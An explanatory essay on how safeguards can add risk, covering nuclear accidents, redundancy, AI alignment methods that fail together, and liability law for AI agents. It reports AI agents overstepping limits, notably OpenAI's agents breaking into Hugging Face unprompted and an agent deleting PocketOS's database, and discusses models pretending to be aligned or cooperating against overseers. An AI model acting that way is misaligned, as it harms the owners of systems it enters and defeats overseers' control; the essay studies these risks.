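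A safeguard can create danger by interacting with the rest of the system in ways its designers did not intend. *Nuclear Power Regulation*, an article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, gives two examples. Insulation protects workers from hot pipes, but it can hide cracks and corrosion from inspectors. Security checks keep intruders out of a plant, but at Three Mile Island they delayed experts who needed to enter. In a later article, Perrow argued that engineers should design safety measures in from the start, because those added afterwards cause a disproportionate share of accidents.

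A safeguard can also create false confidence. Someone who trusts it may watch the system less closely, or assume that somebody else is already dealing with an odd reading. Adding more warnings does not necessarily help. Perrow thought the large number of warnings in a plant was a sign that people often ignored them, since a few would be enough if people heeded them.

Owners may also use a safeguard to run the system harder. According to Dulac and colleagues, Perrow argued that redundancy "encourages risk taking". A railway that fits better brakes may then run its trains faster and lose some of the added safety.

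A safeguard can be worth installing because it lets people run a system harder. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, argues that well-tested protection lets physicists safely operate the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, in a wider range of conditions. The additional science is a benefit, provided the protection is as good as people believe. In September 2008 an electrical fault released several tonnes of helium into the collider's tunnel, much faster than in the worst accident that an earlier safety analysis had considered credible.

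### The Fermi reactor accident

In 1966, a safeguard at the Enrico Fermi nuclear plant in Michigan caused the kind of accident it was supposed to make less dangerous. Liquid sodium cooled the reactor, entering at the bottom of the vessel and flowing up through the fuel. The engineers worried that if the fuel melted, it might collect at the bottom and restart the chain reaction, so the vessel had a cone there to spread the molten fuel out. Late in the project, they covered the cone with six zirconium plates, each about a millimetre thick, to protect it, because zirconium has a high melting point.

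Two of the plates came loose. *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) describes the warnings that followed. In June 1966 the sodium leaving some parts of the core was 20 to 25 per cent hotter than elsewhere, and in August 40 to 47 per cent hotter. The staff suspected faulty instruments and moved four fuel assemblies to check. On 5 October, radiation alarms went off while the operators were raising the reactor's power, and they shut it down. A plate had blocked about 97 per cent of the sodium flow to two fuel assemblies, and both had partly melted.

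NRC's *Fermi*, the regulator's page about the site, says there was no abnormal release to the environment and the reactor restarted three years and nine months later. Dulac and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that the accident permanently disabled the reactor.

The investigation was slow, partly because engineers had to search for a thin piece of metal inside a sealed vessel. Costello (1968), in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, reported that they had found one loose plate and that experiments had reasonably confirmed it could have caused the melting. Two years after the accident, they drained the sodium and found that a second plate, which they had thought was still in place, had also come loose. Costello (1969) judged the second plate more likely to have blocked the flow because it was flatter.

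Perrow's argument fits the accident well, because the plates created a new danger. According to Lochbaum's *Meltdown Proof* (2013), they were meant for a complete loss of cooling flow, which engineers later decided was impossible. The engineers removed the remaining plates and installed equipment to detect malfunctions.

But this was not a system accident. Lochbaum argues that a reviewer could have prevented it by asking what would happen if a plate broke loose, an ordinary question about any part in a stream of coolant. The staff also had four months of warnings. In Reason's terms, the plates were a latent condition that people could have found. The accident is good evidence that a safeguard can cause harm, but it doesn't show that nobody can foresee the harm.

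### Sagan on adding guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the American Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, whose study of near misses had supported Perrow's theory, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards might produce less security. He gave three reasons:

- **Common-mode error:** one cause can defeat several guards at once, and an added guard can be that cause.
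- **Social shirking:** each guard may make less effort because others are also on duty.
- **Overcompensation:** people who feel better protected may take more risks.

A guard who secretly helps an attacker illustrates common-mode error. Suppose one guard in 1,000 would do this. A site with 20 guards has about a 2 per cent chance of employing at least one, and a site with 60 has about a 6 per cent chance. The extra 40 guards make the site safer only if they reduce the danger from outsiders by more than they increase the danger from insiders.

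In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. A simulation can show that Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but not how often real sites have these problems.

Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, described other ways in which more guards might weaken security, such as making guards feel less like valued members of a team. He cited interviews suggesting that this had happened at some American plants after the regulator ordered tighter security. But he noted that, as Sagan himself admitted, such arguments show only that people should think carefully about the number of guards. More guards might still bring a substantial benefit. Sagan identified ways that adding a safeguard can do harm, but his argument doesn't show whether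 the harm exceeds the benefit at a particular site.

### Reason's advice to repair before adding

Reason viewed safeguards more favourably than Perrow did. In 1990 he called the protection they gave against single failures "an enormous engineering achievement", although they also made systems more opaque. But he did not think more "engineering fixes" could solve the remaining problems, so he gave priority to finding latent conditions.

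Safeguards can hide faults because a system with several of them keeps working when one fails. *How Complex Systems Fail* describes complex systems as running despite many flaws, partly because they contain so much redundancy. If a backup takes over smoothly from a broken part, the fault may go unnoticed until the backup breaks too.

Testing and repairing one safeguard can improve safety more than adding a second. Suppose a safeguard has a 1 per cent chance of breaking each year and gives no sign when it does. If nobody tests it for ten years, there is nearly a 10 per cent chance that it is broken by then. With two such safeguards, the chance that both are broken is about 0.9 per cent. But if staff test a single safeguard every month and repair any fault at once, it is out of action only about 0.04 per cent of the time, which makes it about twenty times as dependable as the two untested ones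 after ten years.

Reason still wanted a variety of safeguards, including procedures he thought organizations had neglected, which help people notice and recover from their own errors. He observed that many accidents happen after operators disable a safeguard, often for reasons that seem sensible at the time. A safeguard that constantly interferes with the work is therefore less likely to be on when people need it.

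### Weighing the benefit against the new risk

Perrow's objections and Reason's support for safeguards can be combined in one formula:

new accident rate = λ(1 + r)(1 − c) + δ

Here λ is the old rate of the accidents the safeguard is meant to stop, and c is the share of them it stops. The variable r is the extra risk people take because they feel safer, and δ is the rate of new accidents the safeguard creates.

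Suppose a plant has one accident in 100 years on average, so λ is 0.01 a year. A new safeguard stops 80 per cent of these accidents, but the owner responds by running the plant harder, which alone would raise the accident rate by half. The rate of the original kind of accident falls to 0.01 × 1.5 × 0.2, or 0.003 a year. Whether the plant becomes safer then depends on δ.

| Old rate (λ) | New accidents created (δ) | New rate | Result |
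|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.005 | Half as many accidents |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.010 | No change |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.011 | A tenth more accidents |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0023 | More than twice as many accidents |

The same safeguard can halve the accident rate at a dangerous plant and more than double it at a safer one, because the safer plant has fewer accidents to prevent. The Fermi plates are an extreme case. If the accident they were meant to guard against could not happen, λ was zero and the plates could only add risk.

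Extra risk-taking cancels the benefit of a safeguard more easily when the safeguard is weak. If a safeguard stops 80 per cent of accidents and creates none, people would have to take five times as much risk to cancel the benefit. If it stops 20 per cent, they would have to take 25 per cent more. Perrow's point about running systems harder is therefore a stronger argument against weak safeguards than against good ones.

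His point about new interactions is harder to deal with because δ is hard to estimate. Engineers can often test how many accidents of a known kind a safeguard will stop, but they may discover the new accidents it causes only after they install it. If they leave δ out because they have no figure for it, they will add too many safeguards. Perrow would expect δ to be largest in complex, tightly coupled systems. Reason would reply that people can reduce δ by reviewing the safeguard as carefully as any other part, and can reduce λ by repairing what they already have.

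The formula gives every accident equal weight, however severe, so an owner might reasonably accept several small new accidents to prevent one catastrophe. The old rate, λ, can also change. If, as METR thought, the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because their abilities were limited, λ could rise as the models improve, and the safeguards would then matter more.

### Safeguards that fail together

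Common-cause failure also limits the benefit of an extra layer. Suppose a system has three safeguards, each of which fails 10 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or once in 1,000. But if a shared cause defeats all three 2 per cent of the time, and each still fails 10 per cent of the time overall, they fail together about once in 50, or about twenty times as often.

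A fourth safeguard vulnerable to the same cause would leave the figure at about 2 per cent, however well it worked the rest of the time. A much less reliable one, which failed 30 per cent of the time but for unrelated reasons, would reduce it to about 0.6 per cent. When existing safeguards share a weakness, an unreliable addition can therefore improve safety more than a reliable one if it doesn't have the same weakness.

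People can be the shared cause that makes both a safeguard and its backup fail. Three Mile Island lacked a backup emergency cooling system that regulators required in newer plants, but Perrow thought having one would probably have made no difference. The operators, misled by the pressurizer level, would presumably have cut its flow too.

### Shared failures among AI alignment methods

AI developers often say they rely on defence in depth because no single method is good enough. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether methods for aligning AI with its developers' intentions would fail under the same conditions. Ten methods that each failed 10 per cent of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but would be no better than one method if their failures always coincided.

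They compared seven methods:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another AI does the rating, guided by written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.
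- **Representation engineering:** developers find and change patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, and developers use the combined result to train a stronger one.

Dung and Mai then listed seven conditions in which a method might fail. Leaving out the cases they found unclear, their table gives these results:

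| Condition | Methods that might fail |
|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| AI abilities become extreme or increase in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in their development | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, representation engineering |
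| AI systems cooperate against their overseers | AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more widely | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Models apply what they learned in alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

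Five of the seven conditions threaten all three of the methods easiest to add to current models: human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training. A developer who used all three would have much less protection than three independent layers would give. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since only one condition in the table threatens both. But Dung and Mai knew of no leading language model that used debate, so nobody yet knows how well the combination would work.

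These results are judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Their table is sometimes inconsistent with their explanation. For instance, they write that iterated amplification may have two problems, deception and cooperation between AI systems, but mark it as free of both in the table. Two methods that share a condition also won't necessarily fail together, because each has only some chance of failing when that condition holds. The analysis gives good reason to distrust the figure of one in ten billion, but it can't provide a better estimate.

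Dung and Mai also left out monitoring, safety tests and rules for how people use a model. They consider these additions promising because such measures work very differently from training. For the same reason, a person and an AI may be a better pair of safeguards than two similar AI systems. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, criticizes researchers who judged AI models unsafe for laboratories because the models identified no more than 70 per cent of hazards. If a scientist notices 80 per cent of hazards, an AI notices 70 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they would miss only 6 per cent, while the scientist alone would miss 20 per cent.

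That gain depends on the scientist staying attentive. If the scientist relies on the AI and notices only half the hazards, they miss 15 per cent between them, which is still better than the scientist working alone. If the scientist notices only 30 per cent, the two together miss 21 per cent, and adding the AI has made the laboratory slightly less safe. Radpour considers uncritical trust in a mistaken AI the most dangerous situation, but treats false alarms as little more than an inconvenience. The flood of alarms at Three Mile Island suggests that false alarms can also make real ones harder to notice.

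### Hurried repairs and the outages of November 2026

Repairs can also cause accidents, which complicates Reason's advice. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026) described a series of failures between 11 and 17 November that affected Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency. A network fault at the FAA also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years.

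The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI. But AI had been finding flaws in software, and organizations were hurrying to patch them, which can introduce faults. The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this kind of patching. Hurried patching therefore probably explains that outage, but its role in the others is uncertain.

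A patch corrects a latent condition, as Reason recommended, but it can also introduce a new fault, a risk represented by δ in the formula. Testing the patch for longer should reduce that risk, but it gives attackers more time to exploit the old fault. Installing the patch on a few machines first limits the damage if it is faulty, but updating only some machines can itself cause a failure, as it did at Knight Capital.

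### Removing the hazard instead

Dulac and colleagues, including Leveson, call Perrow's basic argument about redundancy "very compelling", but object that he considered no other engineering remedy. They rank redundancy and protective devices among the least effective and most expensive ways to improve safety, so we can infer little about better methods from the failings of these.

The best way, in their view, is to remove the hazard or make it much less likely. A factory might replace a poisonous chemical with a harmless one, for example, so that nothing poisonous can leak. Engineers can also simplify a system by taking out parts and connections it doesn't need, as they did when removing the plates at Fermi. Or they can decouple it, so that a fault in one part does not quickly affect the others. Simple physical changes can also prevent errors. If each plug fits only the right socket, a technician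 cannot connect the wrong wires.

None of this requires predicting every accident. A ship needs lifeboats whatever might sink it. In the formula, removing a hazard reduces λ directly, and simplifying a system may reduce it without adding a part that can fail. Such changes can still create new accidents. A substitute chemical, for example, may have its own dangers.

Perrow also recommended redesign. In his later article, he added that people should monitor the links between a system's units and that engineers should prefer robust designs to elegant ones. Dulac and colleagues are more hopeful about the results because they think simpler, less tightly coupled designs can usually meet the same basic goals.

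The hazard is often what makes the system useful. A particle beam experiment needs the beam's energy, and an AI agent that writes software needs to be able to change files. But people can remove the part of the hazard that the work doesn't need. At PocketOS, for example, a token that could only manage web addresses would have prevented the deletion without adding another monitor or approval step.

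When the work can't be done without the hazard, someone has to decide how much performance to give up for safety. Dulac and colleagues call such questions "trans-scientific", a term they take from Alvin Weinberg, a former head of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Engineers can estimate how much risk a simpler design would remove and how much it would cost, but they cannot calculate how much risk other people should have to accept.

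## Who is responsible for an accident that is called inevitable?

People who decide how much risk others must accept may be held responsible for the accidents that result. Perrow and Reason both wanted investigators to stop blaming operators, but each directed attention to different people.

For a pure system accident, Perrow held responsible only the people in business and government who decided that the system should exist. In such an accident, as he described it in *Accidents, Normal*, no designer, manager or operator has done anything seriously wrong.

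Reason pointed to designers, managers and regulators, but he cared more about how people explain accidents than about whom they punish. He argued that people keep blaming individuals because it is emotionally more satisfying than blaming an institution, because it suits managers to separate a worker's error from the institution's responsibility, and because it is "legally more convenient, at least in Britain". He thought blaming individuals made organizations less safe, because people who expect blame do not report their mistakes. He cited a judgement that about 90 per cent of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless. He recommended a "just culture", in which people share an understanding of which acts deserve blame.

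Reason's argument for excusing operators can excuse managers too. If a nurse made an error because the ward was short of staff, the manager may have left it short because a government cut the budget. Reason accepted that a decision can create a latent condition without being a mistake. One sensible place to stop tracing responsibility is with anyone who knew, or should have known, about a weakness and had the power to correct it. At Bhopal, that would include the managers who received the auditors' list of defects and did nothing about it.

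### Does "inevitable" excuse everyone?

If nobody could have prevented an accident, nobody seems to deserve blame for it, and any company could try this excuse. Downer takes up the problem because his own theory implies that some accidents are "blameless". He expects people to deny wrongdoing by claiming that an accident was epistemic, meaning that a well-founded but false belief caused it.

He replies that even if some accidents are blameless, others are not. He accepts that people deserve less blame for some accidents than it seems, but offers no simple way to identify these accidents, since every epistemic accident looks foreseeable afterwards. He also points out that in some fields we already separate error from blame. For example, nobody punishes scientists when new research overturns their ideas about cancer. Perrow's theory raises the same difficulty, and people have still gone on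 assigning blame.

The comparison with scientists is limited, because a scientist with a false theory may put nobody in danger, while an airline or an AI company that acts on a false belief can harm people who never agreed to help test it.

An accident may be inevitable if people run a system for long enough, but running a system known to fail is a choice. A company that accepts Perrow's theory cannot claim to be surprised by an accident, because it expected one of some kind, even if it could not have predicted which one.

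This does not make every such choice wrong. Surgeons operate knowing that a few patients will die from complications, and most patients are better off as a result of surgery. Whether a choice was wrong depends on its benefits, the alternatives, and whether the people at risk agreed to it. But someone who made a defensible choice may still owe compensation to the people it harmed.

### Moral crumple zones

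In practice, the blame often falls on whoever was closest to the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, but here blaming the person protects the system.

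One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot switched off, leaving the pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled: its wings no longer produced enough lift. Another tried to push the nose down, but neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. When the nose was at its highest, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

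The official French report named several causes, but American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish argues that the rules for certifying autopilots encourage this kind of blame. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so only the pilot can officially have failed if the handover then goes badly.

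Elish also applies the idea to the Uber crash in Arizona. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and would not rule out charges against the operator. The case fits the idea less well than Flight 447 does, because the operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe by watching the road, although Uber had given her a monitoring task that people do badly.

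Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents because of a software error. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also had no way to tell that anything was wrong unless a patient reported pain. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to appear just after a highly publicized accident.

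A person who approves an AI agent's actions is easy to blame for an accident. The log shows immediately that the person clicked "approve", but finding out why the agent proposed the action may take months.

### Negligence and strict liability

Elish writes about public opinion, but courts also have to decide who pays, and they have two main rules for doing so.

Under negligence law, people are liable if they failed to take reasonable care and so caused a kind of harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. This rule suits latent conditions because, if an ordinary inspection would have found a weakness, a court can ask why nobody carried one out.

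Under strict liability, people pay for the harm that their activity or product causes, however careful they were. American courts apply it to "ultrahazardous" activities such as blasting with explosives, because some danger remains even when everyone takes care. The injured person must still prove the harm and its cause, and usually a defect as well if the claim is about a product. Strict liability suits system accidents, which may involve no carelessness. It also addresses Perrow's complaint about socialized risk by moving the cost of accidents from the public to those who profit from the system.

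An invented accident shows how the rules differ. A company runs an AI agent that controls the heating in 1,000 private homes. One winter, the electricity supplier changes the format of its price data, and the agent reads the new prices as extremely high. In the same week, an update makes the thermostats report the target temperature instead of the actual one. Neither change would do harm alone, but together they lead the agent to turn down the heating on a freezing night while its readings look normal. Pipes burst in 200 homes, causing 2 million euros of damage.

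Suppose first that the company had no separate device to keep the heating on whenever a house came close to freezing. Without one, the chance of such a night is 1 in 10 each year, so the average damage is 200,000 euros a year. The device would cost 50,000 euros a year and would reduce the chance to 1 in 100, and the average damage to 20,000 euros a year.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that leaving out a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the average harm it prevents. The device costs 50,000 euros and prevents 180,000 euros of damage, so the company is negligent. It cannot defend itself by saying that nobody foresaw the combination of the two changes, because courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. Anyone can foresee that a heating system might leave a house too cold.

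Now suppose the company had installed and tested the device, but it failed because of another interaction nobody knew about. The only further precaution was to have staff watch the homes every night, which would have cost 300,000 euros a year to prevent average damage of 20,000 euros. The company took reasonable care, so the households or their insurers bear the loss under negligence, while the company pays under strict liability.

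Strict liability would not persuade the company to hire the night staff, because paying for the damage is much cheaper, but it could change whether the company offers the service. If the service earns 15,000 euros a year before any compensation, the company will keep running it under negligence, but under strict liability it would lose an average of 5,000 euros a year and probably stop. Negligence is mostly about how carefully people ran a system, while strict liability also makes them consider whether to run it, which was the decision that concerned Perrow most.

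All this assumes that the company can pay. If it has only 500,000 euros, the households recover a quarter of their losses under either rule, and the company's owners have less reason to worry about the rest. Strict liability is therefore weakest for catastrophes, unless the law also requires insurance.

### The European directive

European product law falls between the two rules. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and is due to apply from 9 December 2026. Products that companies first supplied before that date stay under the old rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

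The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explicitly treats software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, add that this holds whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

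The manufacturer is liable even if it was not careless, but only if the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Courts must also consider the "reasonably foreseeable" effects of other products used with the product, such as the thermostats in the heating example, so foreseeability still plays some part.

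Opacity could make a defect almost impossible to prove, so the directive helps claimants. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology's complexity would make proof excessively difficult, claimants only need to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. They do not have to explain how an AI system works inside. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

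Another provision limits moral crumple zones, at least for compensation. A manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes an injured person because someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm. If a defective AI system recommends a fatal dose and a nurse approves it, the manufacturer owes the patient's family full compensation, although national law may let it recover some of the money from others.

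The directive defines products broadly but limits which losses it covers. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of data they do not use for work. The directive does not cover purely financial losses. It would not cover the deletion of PocketOS's business database or the losses of investors who traded at the wrong price because of Knight Capital. It also excludes nuclear accidents already covered by international conventions.

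### Risks that nobody could have known about

A manufacturer can also escape liability under the directive by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company knew, so a company cannot use its own failure to investigate as a defence.

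Downer's epistemic accidents fit this defence closely, because engineers had good reasons for a belief that proved false. System accidents fit it less well, because engineers can understand how familiar failures interact without new science. A court would have to decide whether a defect "could be discovered" if engineers would have understood it at once but had no practical way to find it. If the court decides it could, manufacturers will pay for many system accidents but few epistemic ones.

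Applied to the heating accident, the three rules give these results:

| | Negligence | Strict liability with no exceptions | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separate heating device | Company pays | Company pays | Company pays |
| Device failed through an unknown interaction | Households bear the loss | Company pays | Company probably pays, unless it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect |

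AI developers may find the defence hard to use. Under the recitals, it depends on what people knew while the manufacturer controlled the product, and a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. A developer that learns of a dangerous behaviour a year after releasing a model, and can still correct it, probably cannot rely on what people knew at release.

Member states may keep existing laws that remove the defence, and may introduce new ones for specific kinds of product if the public interest justifies it and the measure is proportionate. A government that agreed with Perrow could therefore make the developers of certain AI systems pay even for unknowable defects.

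### The withdrawn AI liability directive

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify European law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The issue returned after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. In October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new legislation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger and wanted the law to cover testing and development as well as finished products. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, was enough.

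The Commission has taken a similar view. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president responsible for technology, has repeatedly called the act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). But safety rules and liability serve different purposes. A regulator can fine a company for breaking a rule, but the fine does not compensate the victim, and the company may have broken no rule if the accident was unforeseeable. The product directive would not fill this gap for Hugging Face, because it compensates only people, not companies.

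### Lawsuits and proposals in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal law on AI liability. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. That September, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court.

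The break-in at Hugging Face was a harder case because nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do it. Reuters reported that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible. Federal computer crime law fits the case awkwardly because it is aimed mainly at intentional break-ins. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether to use that law, consumer protection rules or new legislation, and says existing law may not provide a clear-cut answer. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

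On 29 September 2026, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". Because the group isn't asking for damages, the court may never have to decide who pays when an agent causes harm, even if the group wins.

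Hawley was blunter at a Senate hearing the next day, saying "if you break it, you pay for it." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to attend. But Stanciuc reports that Altman has suggested his own liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

### Should AI developers pay without fault?

The main argument for strict liability is close to Perrow's. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced AI creates some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove, so American courts should treat it as they treat other ultrahazardous activities. Under a negligence rule, victims pay for any harm that occurs despite every reasonable precaution.

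Strict liability might also encourage companies to look for weaknesses. Under negligence, a memo like Michelson's, which described the danger at Three Mile Island before the accident, is evidence that a company could have foreseen the harm. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that nobody write one. Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not the memo exists, so it has more to gain from finding and correcting the danger. This advantage would be smaller if courts added punitive damages for companies that knew about the danger.

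Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, raises three objections to strict liability: it might not work, it could curtail open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The last two arise because developers cannot control how others use their models. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot supervise its use or recall it, and may stop publishing if it has to pay for every misuse. A developer that sells a model to hospitals may prefer to run the medical service itself if it must pay for the hospitals' accidents.

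The objection about control is strong when a customer causes the harm by using a sound model recklessly, but much weaker for the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI ran the agents in its own tests. A law could therefore make whoever runs an agent strictly liable, and make the developer liable as well if the model was defective. That would put the cost on the party that chose to give the agent access to live systems, even when that party could not have predicted what the agent would do.

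Such a rule needs somebody to sue, so it does not reach AI agents with no owner, as Lopez (2026) points out in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*. If the person who started an agent on rented computers cannot be found, there is nobody to pay damages. The most a law can do is require an agent to have an identifiable, insured owner before it gets access to systems where it could do serious harm.
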